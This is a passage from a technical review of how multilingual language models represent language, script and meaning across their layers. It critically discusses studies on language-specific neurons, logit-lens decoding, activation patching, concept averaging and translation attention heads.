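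The similarity between native and romanized neuron lists was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the lists are equally long, they share about 20% of their neurons in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Verma and colleagues call the lists nearly disjoint, which describes the smaller model better. Both averages are far above chance, since two random lists of 1% of the neurons would score about 0.005. The similarity between romanized languages and English was near zero, so romanized Hindi doesn't activate the model's English neurons.

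In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16. The vocabulary account predicts lower overlap near the first and last layers, but it doesn't explain why fewer than half the neurons are the same even at the peak.

Removing the diacritic from "phūl" changes neither the language nor the script, but the neuron lists for the two romanized versions overlapped only slightly more than either did with the list for the native script. Many of the neurons therefore seem to respond to something narrower than a script, such as particular letters or tokens.

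The method probably exaggerates the differences between the native and romanized lists, because LAPE ranks neurons against each other. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script and 5% of tokens in other languages. On native text, neurons that respond only to Devanagari letters may push it out of the top 1%. On romanized text those neurons don't fire, so the first neuron may make the list. It would then count as a difference between the lists even though it responds identically to both scripts. The English results suggest that this happens, because romanization leaves English text essentially unchanged, yet the study found some English neurons only on the native list. Measuring how often the neurons on each list fire on the other version of the text would avoid the problem.

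### Shuffled words

In a second test, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the words and their script. LAPE selected mostly the same neurons for the shuffled text as for the original. The average similarity between the two sets was about 0.60, and similarity often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, including Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and those written in Cyrillic.

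Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a program that shuffles text at spaces would leave much of it in its original order. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so their results are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the neurons don't depend on word order. But shuffled Russian still consists of Russian words in Cyrillic letters, so the test can't distinguish a neuron that detects the script from one that detects common words.

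Neurons that LAPE selects in both the native and romanized scripts are better candidates for language detectors than neurons it selects in only one. The study tested how well each neuron's average activation predicted properties of a language, such as its family, syntax and sounds, and the neurons selected in both scripts predicted them better.

### Replacing and silencing the neurons

Verma and colleagues also tested what the neurons do. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the activations of selected Hindi neurons with those neurons' averages on English text, and they did the reverse for English. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is how uncertain the model's predictions are. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexity after the replacement divided by the perplexity before it.

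| Neurons replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, on the native list only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Hindi, on both lists | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| English, on the native list only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, on both lists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The ratio of 0.31 in Hindi is low because many continuations switched to fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict. A ratio below 1 would normally mean better predictions, but here the perplexity was measured on the model's own output. On a fixed Hindi text, a model that had begun to predict English would score worse. In Llama-3-8B, the same replacement raised perplexity almost eightfold, which the study attributes to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

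The ratio is therefore not a reliable measure of what happened. The scoring may also be flawed, because the reported changes imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity above 2,000 on English, far higher than such models usually have on ordinary prose. The switches in the generated text are better evidence that these neurons help keep the model writing in Hindi. However, a switch from Hindi to English changes both language and script, so it doesn't show which of them the neurons control.

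Another experiment comes closer to separating language from script. The researchers set to zero the neurons that LAPE selected on both normal and shuffled text. In Llama-3.2-1B, this multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. The model also began to mix scripts within words, writing the Hindi word for "tenants", किरायेदारों, as "किरायedarों", with Latin letters in the middle. It still produced the right word, so at least some of these neurons seem to affect the choice of script more than the choice of word. Other continuations switched to English, which suggests that some of the neurons also help select the language.

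### Tokenization and unfamiliar spellings

Romanization changes a text's tokens as well as its script. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization can't be the whole explanation because the lists still differ in the middle layers, well after the embedding. But differences between tokens can persist in the residual stream, so a neuron in layer 9 can still respond to them. The model also has to keep information about the script through the middle layers so that it can continue romanized Hindi in Latin letters. One would therefore expect low overlap in those layers whether the neurons respond to scripts or to tokens.

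Romanized text is also rarer in training data, and an automatic transliterator may not use the spellings that people type. The models might simply not recognize much of it as Hindi or Japanese. The study's reply is that larger models can translate romanized text into English. It scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a reference translation:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized |
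|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The reply is convincing for Russian, which Llama-3-8B translates almost as well from Latin letters as from Cyrillic. It is only partly convincing for Hindi and fails for Japanese. Llama-3.2-1B, the source of most of the detailed results, translates romanized Hindi badly. Llama-3-8B translates romanized text better and its lists overlap more, as one would expect if familiarity with romanized text mattered. But the two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

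### Serbian in its two everyday scripts

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, objects that romanizing a text changes how natural it is as well as its script. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert between them without losing information. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token of each.

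The same Serbian sentence written in the two scripts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.73. An English sentence and its paraphrase scored 0.63, and a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic, scored 0.50. Changing the script therefore made less difference than changing the wording or the language. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller test by the same researcher, found that similarity between the two scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion. For unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts, similarity fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

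These results don't directly contradict the romanization study, because Karne counted every active feature, including those for meaning, while LAPE keeps only the most selective units. A model could share most of its features between the scripts and still have a few hundred neurons that respond to Cyrillic alone. Also, the last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, so features that respond to Cyrillic letters may be inactive there. Running LAPE on Serbian in both scripts, and on Russian and Croatian, would test more directly whether the neurons respond to a language or to its script.

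In the Serbian results, similarity between the two scripts stays high through most of the network and drops sharply near the output, while similarity between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, likewise found that the vectors for native and romanized Hindi become less similar in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They made the model answer a Hindi question in Latin letters, with the meaning largely intact, by adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer. They also identified late attention heads that help select the script. The model can therefore change script without changing language, so a neuron in the late layers could respond to either the script or the language.

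### Languages that share a script

Script can't explain why some neurons respond to French but not to Spanish, since both use the Latin alphabet. A neuron that fires on any text in that alphabet is active on too many languages for LAPE to select it. French neurons must therefore respond to something else, such as common words, spelling patterns or grammar.

Related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Language Arithmetics* found 290 neurons specific to both Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.61, more than twice the average between native and romanized text in Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the Swedish and Danish lists come from a single LAPE run, but two related languages in one script seem to share more neurons than one language in two scripts.

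The same study found 781 neurons for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan, compared with about 380 for Swedish, and the languages in non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with those in Latin script. Hindi's count may include neurons that detect its script, in addition to the kind of neurons that Swedish has. But Hindi and Tibetan are also less closely related to the other languages in the comparison, which could raise their counts too.

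Languages can share neurons without sharing a script. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) applied LAPE to SeaLLMs3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Italian, French and Portuguese shared neurons, as did Indonesian and Malay. But Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters, also overlapped moderately with Thai, which doesn't.

Sharing a script with English doesn't determine how many language-specific neurons a language has in the early layers either. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that languages whose vectors start out close to those of English, such as Dutch and Italian, have far fewer language-specific neurons in the first layers. But LAPE finds an early cluster in LLaMA-2 for French and Spanish, which also use Latin letters, so the cluster for these languages needs an explanation other than script.

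Frequent words are a plausible cue for distinguishing languages that share a script, such as German and English. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studied a German neuron in the fourth of six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model. Its activation alone distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. When the researchers fixed the activation at its average on English text, the model's prediction error on German rose by more than 10%. The neuron directly raised the scores of common German tokens and had almost no effect on common English ones. Neurons in later layers that complete frequent German word sequences also depended on it.

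The experiment compared only two languages, so the neuron might also respond to Dutch. Its effect on German tokens reflects its output, which may not match the inputs that activate it. Researchers could test whether the early French neurons in LLaMA-2 respond to nearby common words by replacing only the articles, prepositions and conjunctions in French text with Spanish ones.

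## The middle layers: shared meaning and remaining language information

Calling the middle layers language-neutral can mean three things: that few neurons there respond selectively to one language, that these layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, or that they no longer contain information about which language the text is in. The layer counts support the first claim for most models. The second claim can be true even if the third is false, because a layer could represent "flower" and फूल in the same way and still encode, in another part of the vector, that the text is Hindi. The evidence for shared meaning is good, but language identity remains detectable in the middle layers of the models researchers have tested.

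### English words on the way to Chinese ones

Wendler and colleagues gave the three LLaMA-2 models prompts that have only one sensible next word. The models had to translate a word, repeat the previous word, or fill in the word missing from a simple definition. The Chinese answers were 139 words that are each a single token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary, as are their English translations. The logit lens could therefore give one probability for 花 and one for "flower" after every layer.

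In the translation and definition tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. In the 70B model, the lens gave almost uniform predictions over the vocabulary in layers 1 to 40. In layers 41 to 70, the predictions narrowed to a few tokens, and the English word was more likely than the Chinese word. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was more likely.

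About 90% of LLaMA-2's training data is English, so it would be natural to conclude that the model translates into English, solves the task and translates back. Wendler and colleagues argue for something less literal. They measured how much of a middle-layer vector $h$ lies in directions that affect token scores at all, using a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over tokens } t \text{ of } \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{average over pairs of tokens } s,t \text{ of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t)},$$

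where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$. A vector that is as close to the tokens as they are to each other has an energy of 1. In the 70B model, the energy stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to about 0.3. Most of a middle-layer vector is therefore invisible to the lens, and the English word describes only the small part that is visible.

They propose that the middle layers operate in a concept space. A vector for the concept of a flower lies near all the tokens that can express it, and nearest to the English one because the model was trained on so much English. On this view, the lens shows "flower" because that token is nearest, and the model need not have produced the English word. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the lens can't show what else the vector contains.

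The vocabulary may also affect how strongly English appears. In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Languages with more single-token words departed further from the English-first pattern. Four languages are too few to confirm this relationship, but part of the apparent detour through English may occur because other languages lack suitable tokens.

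The English phase doesn't coincide with the layers that have the fewest language-specific neurons. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found the lowest counts in layers 5 to 47, where the logit lens mostly shows no sensible word in any language. By layers 54 to 64, where English still leads, the counts for French, Spanish and Indonesian have risen to their second peak. The logit lens therefore provides little information about most of the layers where language-specific neurons are scarcest.

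### Swapping the language and the concept

To find out what the middle layers contain, researchers can copy a vector from one run of a model into another and see how the answer changes. This is called activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to word translation in LLaMA-2 7B. In one of their examples, a first prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and a second asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They took the residual stream vector at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same layer in the second. The answer to the second prompt then depended on the layer, counting from zero:

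| Layer of the swap | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | Lemon | Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | limone | Lemon | Italian |
| 17 to 31 | libro | Book | Italian |

Up to layer 11, the inserted vector did not change the answer. From about layer 12 it carried the output language but not yet the concept, and a few layers later it carried both. The model therefore determined the output language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

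This pattern leaves two possibilities. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might hold a specifically German "book" and translate from that. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept across prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). If a vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

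$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i},$$

and the concept survives intact. If each language has its own representation of a book, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use.

They inserted the average at the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every later one. The model was more likely to translate the concept into Chinese with this average than with a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so averaging alone does not explain the improvement. The result was the same for Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and LLaMA-2 70B. LLaMA-2 7B could also define an averaged concept about as well as when it received the word directly.

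This is stronger evidence for shared meaning than the logit lens provides, because the model has to use the averaged vector to get the answer right. However, the evidence comes from single words with simple meanings. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The experiment also does not rule out English as the shared form. If the model converted all five words for "book" into an English representation, their average would work just as well.

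### Shared meaning without English

Models with other training data help answer that question. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in LLaMA-2, Llama 3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. At each layer, they measured the similarity between each sentence and its translation, then subtracted the average similarity between unrelated sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers of all four models.

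The logit lens gave different results in those layers for different models. English tokens dominated when Llama 3 processed Chinese text, and Chinese tokens dominated when Baichuan-2 processed English text. BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, had no clearly dominant language, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. A model can therefore share meaning across languages even if its middle layers don't decode into English or any other language.

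LAPE finds no language-specific neurons in the first four layers of the 7B version of BLOOM. Yet BLOOM's representations of translations still become more alike than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This counts against Tang and colleagues' view that a model needs many language-specific neurons near the input to bring languages together.

Harrasse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from models they trained themselves, in which shared circuits formed even without English or any dominant language.

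Individual neurons in BLOOM also come to represent the same concept in several languages. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used the AP test to find neurons that respond to concepts such as "earthquake", rather than to languages. As training went on, the neurons that identified a concept in one language increasingly identified it in others. They then fixed the 500 neurons that best identified a concept in Spanish text at their typical values for that concept while BLOOM-560M generated text freely. An early version wrote in Spanish, but later versions wrote about the same concept mainly in English. The neurons were no longer specific to Spanish, and the choice of English must have come from elsewhere in the model.

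Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, combines shared meaning and language information in one computation. When prompts in English, French and Chinese ask for the opposite of "small", the model uses many of the same features across all three languages. Of 27 features that represent the shared steps, 20 are active on all three prompts, although only 10 have a large influence on the answer in all three. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, makes the model give a synonym in each prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" makes it give the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Replacing the features that track the language changes only the language of the answer.

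The operation, the word and the language are therefore separable in this model, at least for one simple task. Some replacements needed activations about six times normal strength, so the features involved may be only part of the mechanism. In a broader comparison of translated paragraphs, the share of features active in both languages is highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers, as the usual account predicts.

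### Whether models decide in English

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the main argument for a more literal role for English. The study had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin and checked, for each word, whether the logit lens had shown its English equivalent. In Mandarin, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

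Nouns and verbs appeared in English first much more often than grammatical words did. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it showed no English counterpart for *du* or *le*. So the middle layers don't hold a complete English draft of the sentence, even in an English-dominated model.

Schut and colleagues also tried to make the models write about a given topic by adding a vector for that topic to the residual stream. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

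That inference may not hold, because a model trained mostly on English may extract a topic more cleanly from English sentences, and a cleaner vector would steer better even in a fully shared space. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging over languages improved the concept vectors, which suggests that noise in the vectors matters. Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, steering the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text in Llama 3 with the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad". The English words worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese ones, as expected if the space is shared.

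The logit lens is another weak point. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a clustering method to the same vectors in a range of models. The clustering method fits one cluster per language to the vectors in each layer, then finds which cluster a new vector most resembles. On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more weight to English in the later layers than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the logit lens and the clustering method was largest between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

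The tuned lens is unreliable here because its training biases it towards the final answer. The clusters don't have this problem. A vector can evidently lie among the vectors of Turkish text and still give an English token the highest score when the unembedding converts it. Clustering and decoding measure different things, and neither alone identifies the language in which a model "thinks". But Bayazit and colleagues also found real differences between models when they used decoding. In translation tasks without any English, English words were strong candidates in LLaMA-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

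Schut and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and Dumas. A model may encode a concept in a shared form but use a more English form when it writes, or models may behave differently on single-word tasks than in open-ended writing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been decisively tested.

Two experiments could help distinguish the views. The first would steer a model with topic vectors averaged over many non-English languages and compare the results with those from English vectors. If the averages worked as well, the advantage of English would come from cleaner vectors. The second would use distinctions that English doesn't make. For example, French *savoir* and *connaître* both translate as "know", while Chinese usually separates the two senses as 知道 and 认识. A model translating from French to Chinese would lose the distinction if its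 middle layers held only the English word, but could preserve it if they held a concept that merely lies close to "know".

The evidence so far fits the view that models use shared concepts with a bias towards the dominant training language better than the view that they make decisions in English words. This bias can arise when the model converts shared concepts into output words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the shared features that promote "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents.

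### Languages remain apart in every layer

None of this requires a model to lose information about the input language. Martins and Dunn ran four experiments on Llama 3.2 1B to test whether it does lose that information. They first took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors in each sentence to get one vector per layer. They then averaged all the sentence vectors for each language to get its centroid, and checked which centroid each sentence was closest to.

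Almost every sentence in every layer was closest to the centroid of its own language. In layer 8, halfway through the model, this held for 99.7% of the Portuguese sentences, 98.4% of the Spanish and 99.1% of the French. The clusters overlapped more there than in the last layer but were still distinct. Repeating the test with TED talks gave similar results, and the lowest figure, 92% for French, was in layer 3 rather than in the middle.

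Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organizing the vectors, even when the content is the same, but their experiment shows only that a language component is present, not that it is larger than the content component. Suppose the content part of each vector has length 10 and is spread evenly over the model's 2,048 dimensions, while the language part has length 1 and always points the same way for a given language. Along any one direction, the content typically contributes only about $10/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.22$, so nearly every sentence would be closest to its own language's centroid, even though content made up about 99% of the squared length.

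The experiment is therefore compatible with shared meaning in the same layers. Some tests, such as the one von Rad and colleagues used, look for a sentence's translation among other sentences in the translation's language. A constant language component has little effect on these tests because all the candidates share it, so both kinds of test can give high scores for the same layer.

The second and third experiments used 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers, these strings lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters. They were closer to Portuguese in the first three layers and closer to Spanish from layer 4 on, except at layer 8. Martins and Dunn interpret this as a default preference for Spanish.

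The results from the last few layers raise some doubt about the method. In layer 15, all the strings were closest to the French centroid, including those that began with a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. The centroids came from parliamentary speeches, and in the late layers they apparently don't suit short sentences adapted from news reports. The apparent preference for Spanish is more credible in the middle layers, where clearly Portuguese and clearly Spanish strings mostly fell into the right clusters.

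Martins and Dunn then put an unambiguous sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French before each ambiguous one, and measured how far the ambiguous sentence's vector moved towards the centroid of that language. It moved least in the first and last layers, especially when the context was French. They infer that these layers represent the sentence more firmly as not French, which would mean they contain more language-specific information than the middle layers. This partly supports the layout that the paper's title disputes. But the first layer's result has a simpler explanation, because context has passed through only one round of attention there and has had little chance to change the vector.

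The fourth experiment was the classifier for about 200 languages, whose average F1 score hardly changed between layers. The scores for individual languages are more informative than the average:

| Layer | Average, all languages | English | Spanish | Hindi | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
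| 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The classifier recognizes Thai almost perfectly in every layer, and no other language in the data uses the Thai script. It often confuses Hindi with the several other languages that use Devanagari. Script therefore explains some of the classifier's success, but not its high scores for Spanish and Portuguese, which are as high in the middle layers as in any others. The score for English dips in layers 10 and 11, as one would expect if other languages came closer to English there, but the dip is small and comes from a single model.

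### Language information without selective neurons

Averaging over a sentence makes language easier to detect, because small differences that recur at many tokens add up while much of the variation between words cancels out. Riemenschneider and Frank instead trained classifiers on the vector of one randomly chosen token per sentence, and accuracy did fall in the middle layers. In BLOOM-560M, which has 24 layers, accuracy rose from 57% in the first layer to a peak at layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then rose again. In XLM-R, a 12-layer encoder, it fell from 78% in the first layer to 49% in the fifth and ended at 89%.

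These drops are large, but a score of 49% is still far above chance with dozens of languages to choose from. The classifiers also had only 80 training sentences per language, compared with about 4,000 in Martins and Dunn's experiment, which may exaggerate the drops. Together, the two studies suggest that the middle layers carry a weaker language signal at each token, but one still strong enough to identify the language of a whole sentence.

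A comparison of training stages supports the idea that models learn this weakening. After 1,000 training steps, BLOOM-560M had high accuracy in all layers, and the dip appeared only later. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the model replaces separate representations with shared ones because its capacity is limited, though the timing alone doesn't show that this is the cause.

A signal of this kind can exist in a layer with hardly any selective neurons. Suppose the vector that a neuron receives is the sum of a content part $c$ and a language part $\ell$. The neuron's input is then

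$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = w_{\text{in}} \cdot c + w_{\text{in}} \cdot \ell.$$

If $w_{\text{in}}$ is nearly perpendicular to the language parts, the second term is close to zero and the neuron fires equally often on Hindi and English text with the same content. A layer of such neurons would score as language-neutral under LAPE, even though $\ell$ was still in the residual stream.

LLaMA-2 7B appears to work in roughly this way. Layers 3 to 16 make up 44% of the network but contain only 9% of the neurons that LAPE identifies as language-specific. Yet Dumas and colleagues could change the output language by swapping vectors from about layer 12 on. Information about the output language was therefore present in layers with few language-specific neurons. The swaps also showed that the model used this information, which a classifier alone could not have shown. Attention could have moved the information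 from earlier in the prompt to the last token without using language-specific neurons.

Martins and Dunn's results therefore refute the claim that the middle layers contain no language information, at least in Llama 3.2 1B, but not the claim that few neurons there are language-selective. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that the results don't rule out shared concepts, and suggest describing layers by how strongly they express language identity instead of dividing them into language-specific and language-neutral ones.

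Their model is also poorly suited to testing the conventional layout, because LAPE finds no early cluster in it. But the same contrast between vectors and neurons appears in a larger model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. *CLaS-Bench* reports classifiers with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 on, well before the layers that hold most of that model's language-specific neurons.

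## The last layers and the output vocabulary

By the end of its middle layers, a model may represent both that the next word means "flower" and that the text is in Hindi. It still has to give one token in its vocabulary the highest score. Late neurons can change these scores directly, by an amount that takes only a short calculation to find.

### From a neuron to a token score

The unembedding scores a token $t$ by taking the dot product of its row, $u_t$, with the final residual stream vector. Because that vector is a sum, each neuron contributes a term of its own to the score:

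$$z_t = u_t \cdot (\text{embedding} + \text{attention outputs}) + \sum_n a_n\,(w_n \cdot u_t).$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is the vector it writes. The term $a_n(w_n \cdot u_t)$ is the neuron's direct effect on the token. (The formula leaves out the final rescaling, which mainly divides every term by the same number.)

Suppose a neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the output matrix's rows for Hindi tokens and −0.1 with its rows for English tokens. At an activation of 3, the neuron raises every Hindi score by 1.2 and lowers every English score by 0.3. This shifts the difference between the scores by 1.5 in favor of Hindi, which multiplies the odds of a Hindi token over an English one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

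This neuron helps the model choose a language but not a word, because it raises फूल ("flower") and लाल ("red") equally. Now suppose that other neurons add 2 to the scores of all tokens that mean "flower", whatever their language. If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, and each were a single token, the result would be:

| Token | Effect of meaning | Effect of language | Total | Probability | Probability without the language neuron |
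|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| फूल | 2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 72% | 44% |
| flower | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 16% | 44% |
| लाल | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 10% | 6% |
| red | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2% | 6% |

In this example, the unembedding translates "flower" into Hindi, because the row for फूल shares one component with "flower" and another with other Hindi tokens. No neuron responds specifically to the Hindi word.

The scheme fails when a word has no token of its own. In LLaMA-2's vocabulary, the first token of फूल ("flower") is the letter फ, which also begins फल ("fruit"). The row for फ can't represent "flower" specifically, so some part of the network has to determine the spelling. A vocabulary that splits Hindi words into small pieces therefore leaves more word-specific computation to the layers before the unembedding.

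### What the unembedding requires

The vector $w_n$ is the same in every context, so a neuron can favour Hindi tokens in Hindi text without favouring them in English text only if its activation differs between the two. Any neuron that helps select the language through its direct effect must therefore activate differently in different languages.

These neurons don't have to be highly selective, though. A thousand neurons with slightly different activations in Hindi and English could shift the scores as much as a few Hindi neurons, and attention could write the same direction without any neurons. They don't have to be in the last layers either, because a push towards Hindi tokens from layer 5 would stay in the residual stream unless something cancelled it. But Wendler and colleagues found that most of a middle-layer vector in LLaMA-2 lies in directions with little effect on token scores, so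 at least in that model, much of the conversion into token scores seems to happen late.

LAPE's firing-rate threshold excludes neurons that promote single words, but a neuron that promotes Hindi tokens in general is useful at almost every position in Hindi text, so it could easily pass. The late clusters that LAPE finds are therefore more likely to contain neurons for choosing a language, or a broad class of its tokens, than neurons for choosing single words.

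*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives some evidence of which tokens late units promote. It multiplied the output directions of language-specific features by the unembedding. Features from shallower layers mostly promoted generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while those from deeper layers increasingly promoted tokens of their own language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suggests that neurons specialise, with some helping to produce a particular part of speech in one language. Such neurons would fall between the two kinds in the example.

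The direct effect is only part of what a neuron does, because later attention heads and neurons can strengthen, cancel or transform its output. The calculation is therefore most reliable in the last layer and less so for neurons twenty layers before the end, such as many of the French neurons in LLaMA-2 70B.

### When the output language becomes fixed

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the language of a translation from its content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the residual stream vector at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they also copied the vector from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, that effect can't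 come from the sentence's content.

In Gemma-3-4B, copying in a vector taken from a translation into English had almost no effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English, and a vector from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. At layer 17, the vector from the right sentence began to work better. In a reading test with four answer choices, accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while vectors from other questions left it near chance.

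Switching the output to a language other than English usually required a later layer. The table gives the layer at which each effect began. The last column comes from two pairs of closely related target languages, Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Switch between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
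| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the last switch falls within layers 17 to 28, where *Language Arithmetics* found most of the language-specific neurons. The match is suggestive, but the last column is the weakest part of the evidence. In Gemma, the copied vector changed at most 12% of outputs from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for switches to English. The onset layer describes only the outputs that changed.

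A patch may fail because the patched token is the colon after the target language's name, and attention heads in later layers can still read the name from the position before it. On this interpretation, the target language becomes fixed at the last position only after those heads have read it. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that other positions may carry information about the target language.

### Heads that name the language and neurons that express it

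Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for such heads directly. They gave models example translations in either the right language or a mixture of languages, then tested which attention heads could repair the damage caused by the mixture. To find heads that carry the meaning across, they instead paired source sentences with target sentences that didn't match. In Gemma-3-12B, the two groups were mostly separate, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.13 between the top 5% of heads for each.

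Switching off 1% of that model's heads, all from the language group, left it unable to translate from English into the requested language. It mixed several languages within a sentence instead. When the target was English, it still wrote in English, but its translations got worse. English therefore seems to be the default that these heads override.

The positions of the language heads agree fairly well with the patching results. In Gemma-3-4B, the two strongest language heads are in layers 17 and 24, and Qian and Scherrer's switches between related languages begin at layer 24. In LLaMA-2 7B, four prominent language heads for translation into Chinese are in layers 12, 14, 16 and 30, and Dumas and colleagues' swaps began to change the output language at about layer 12.

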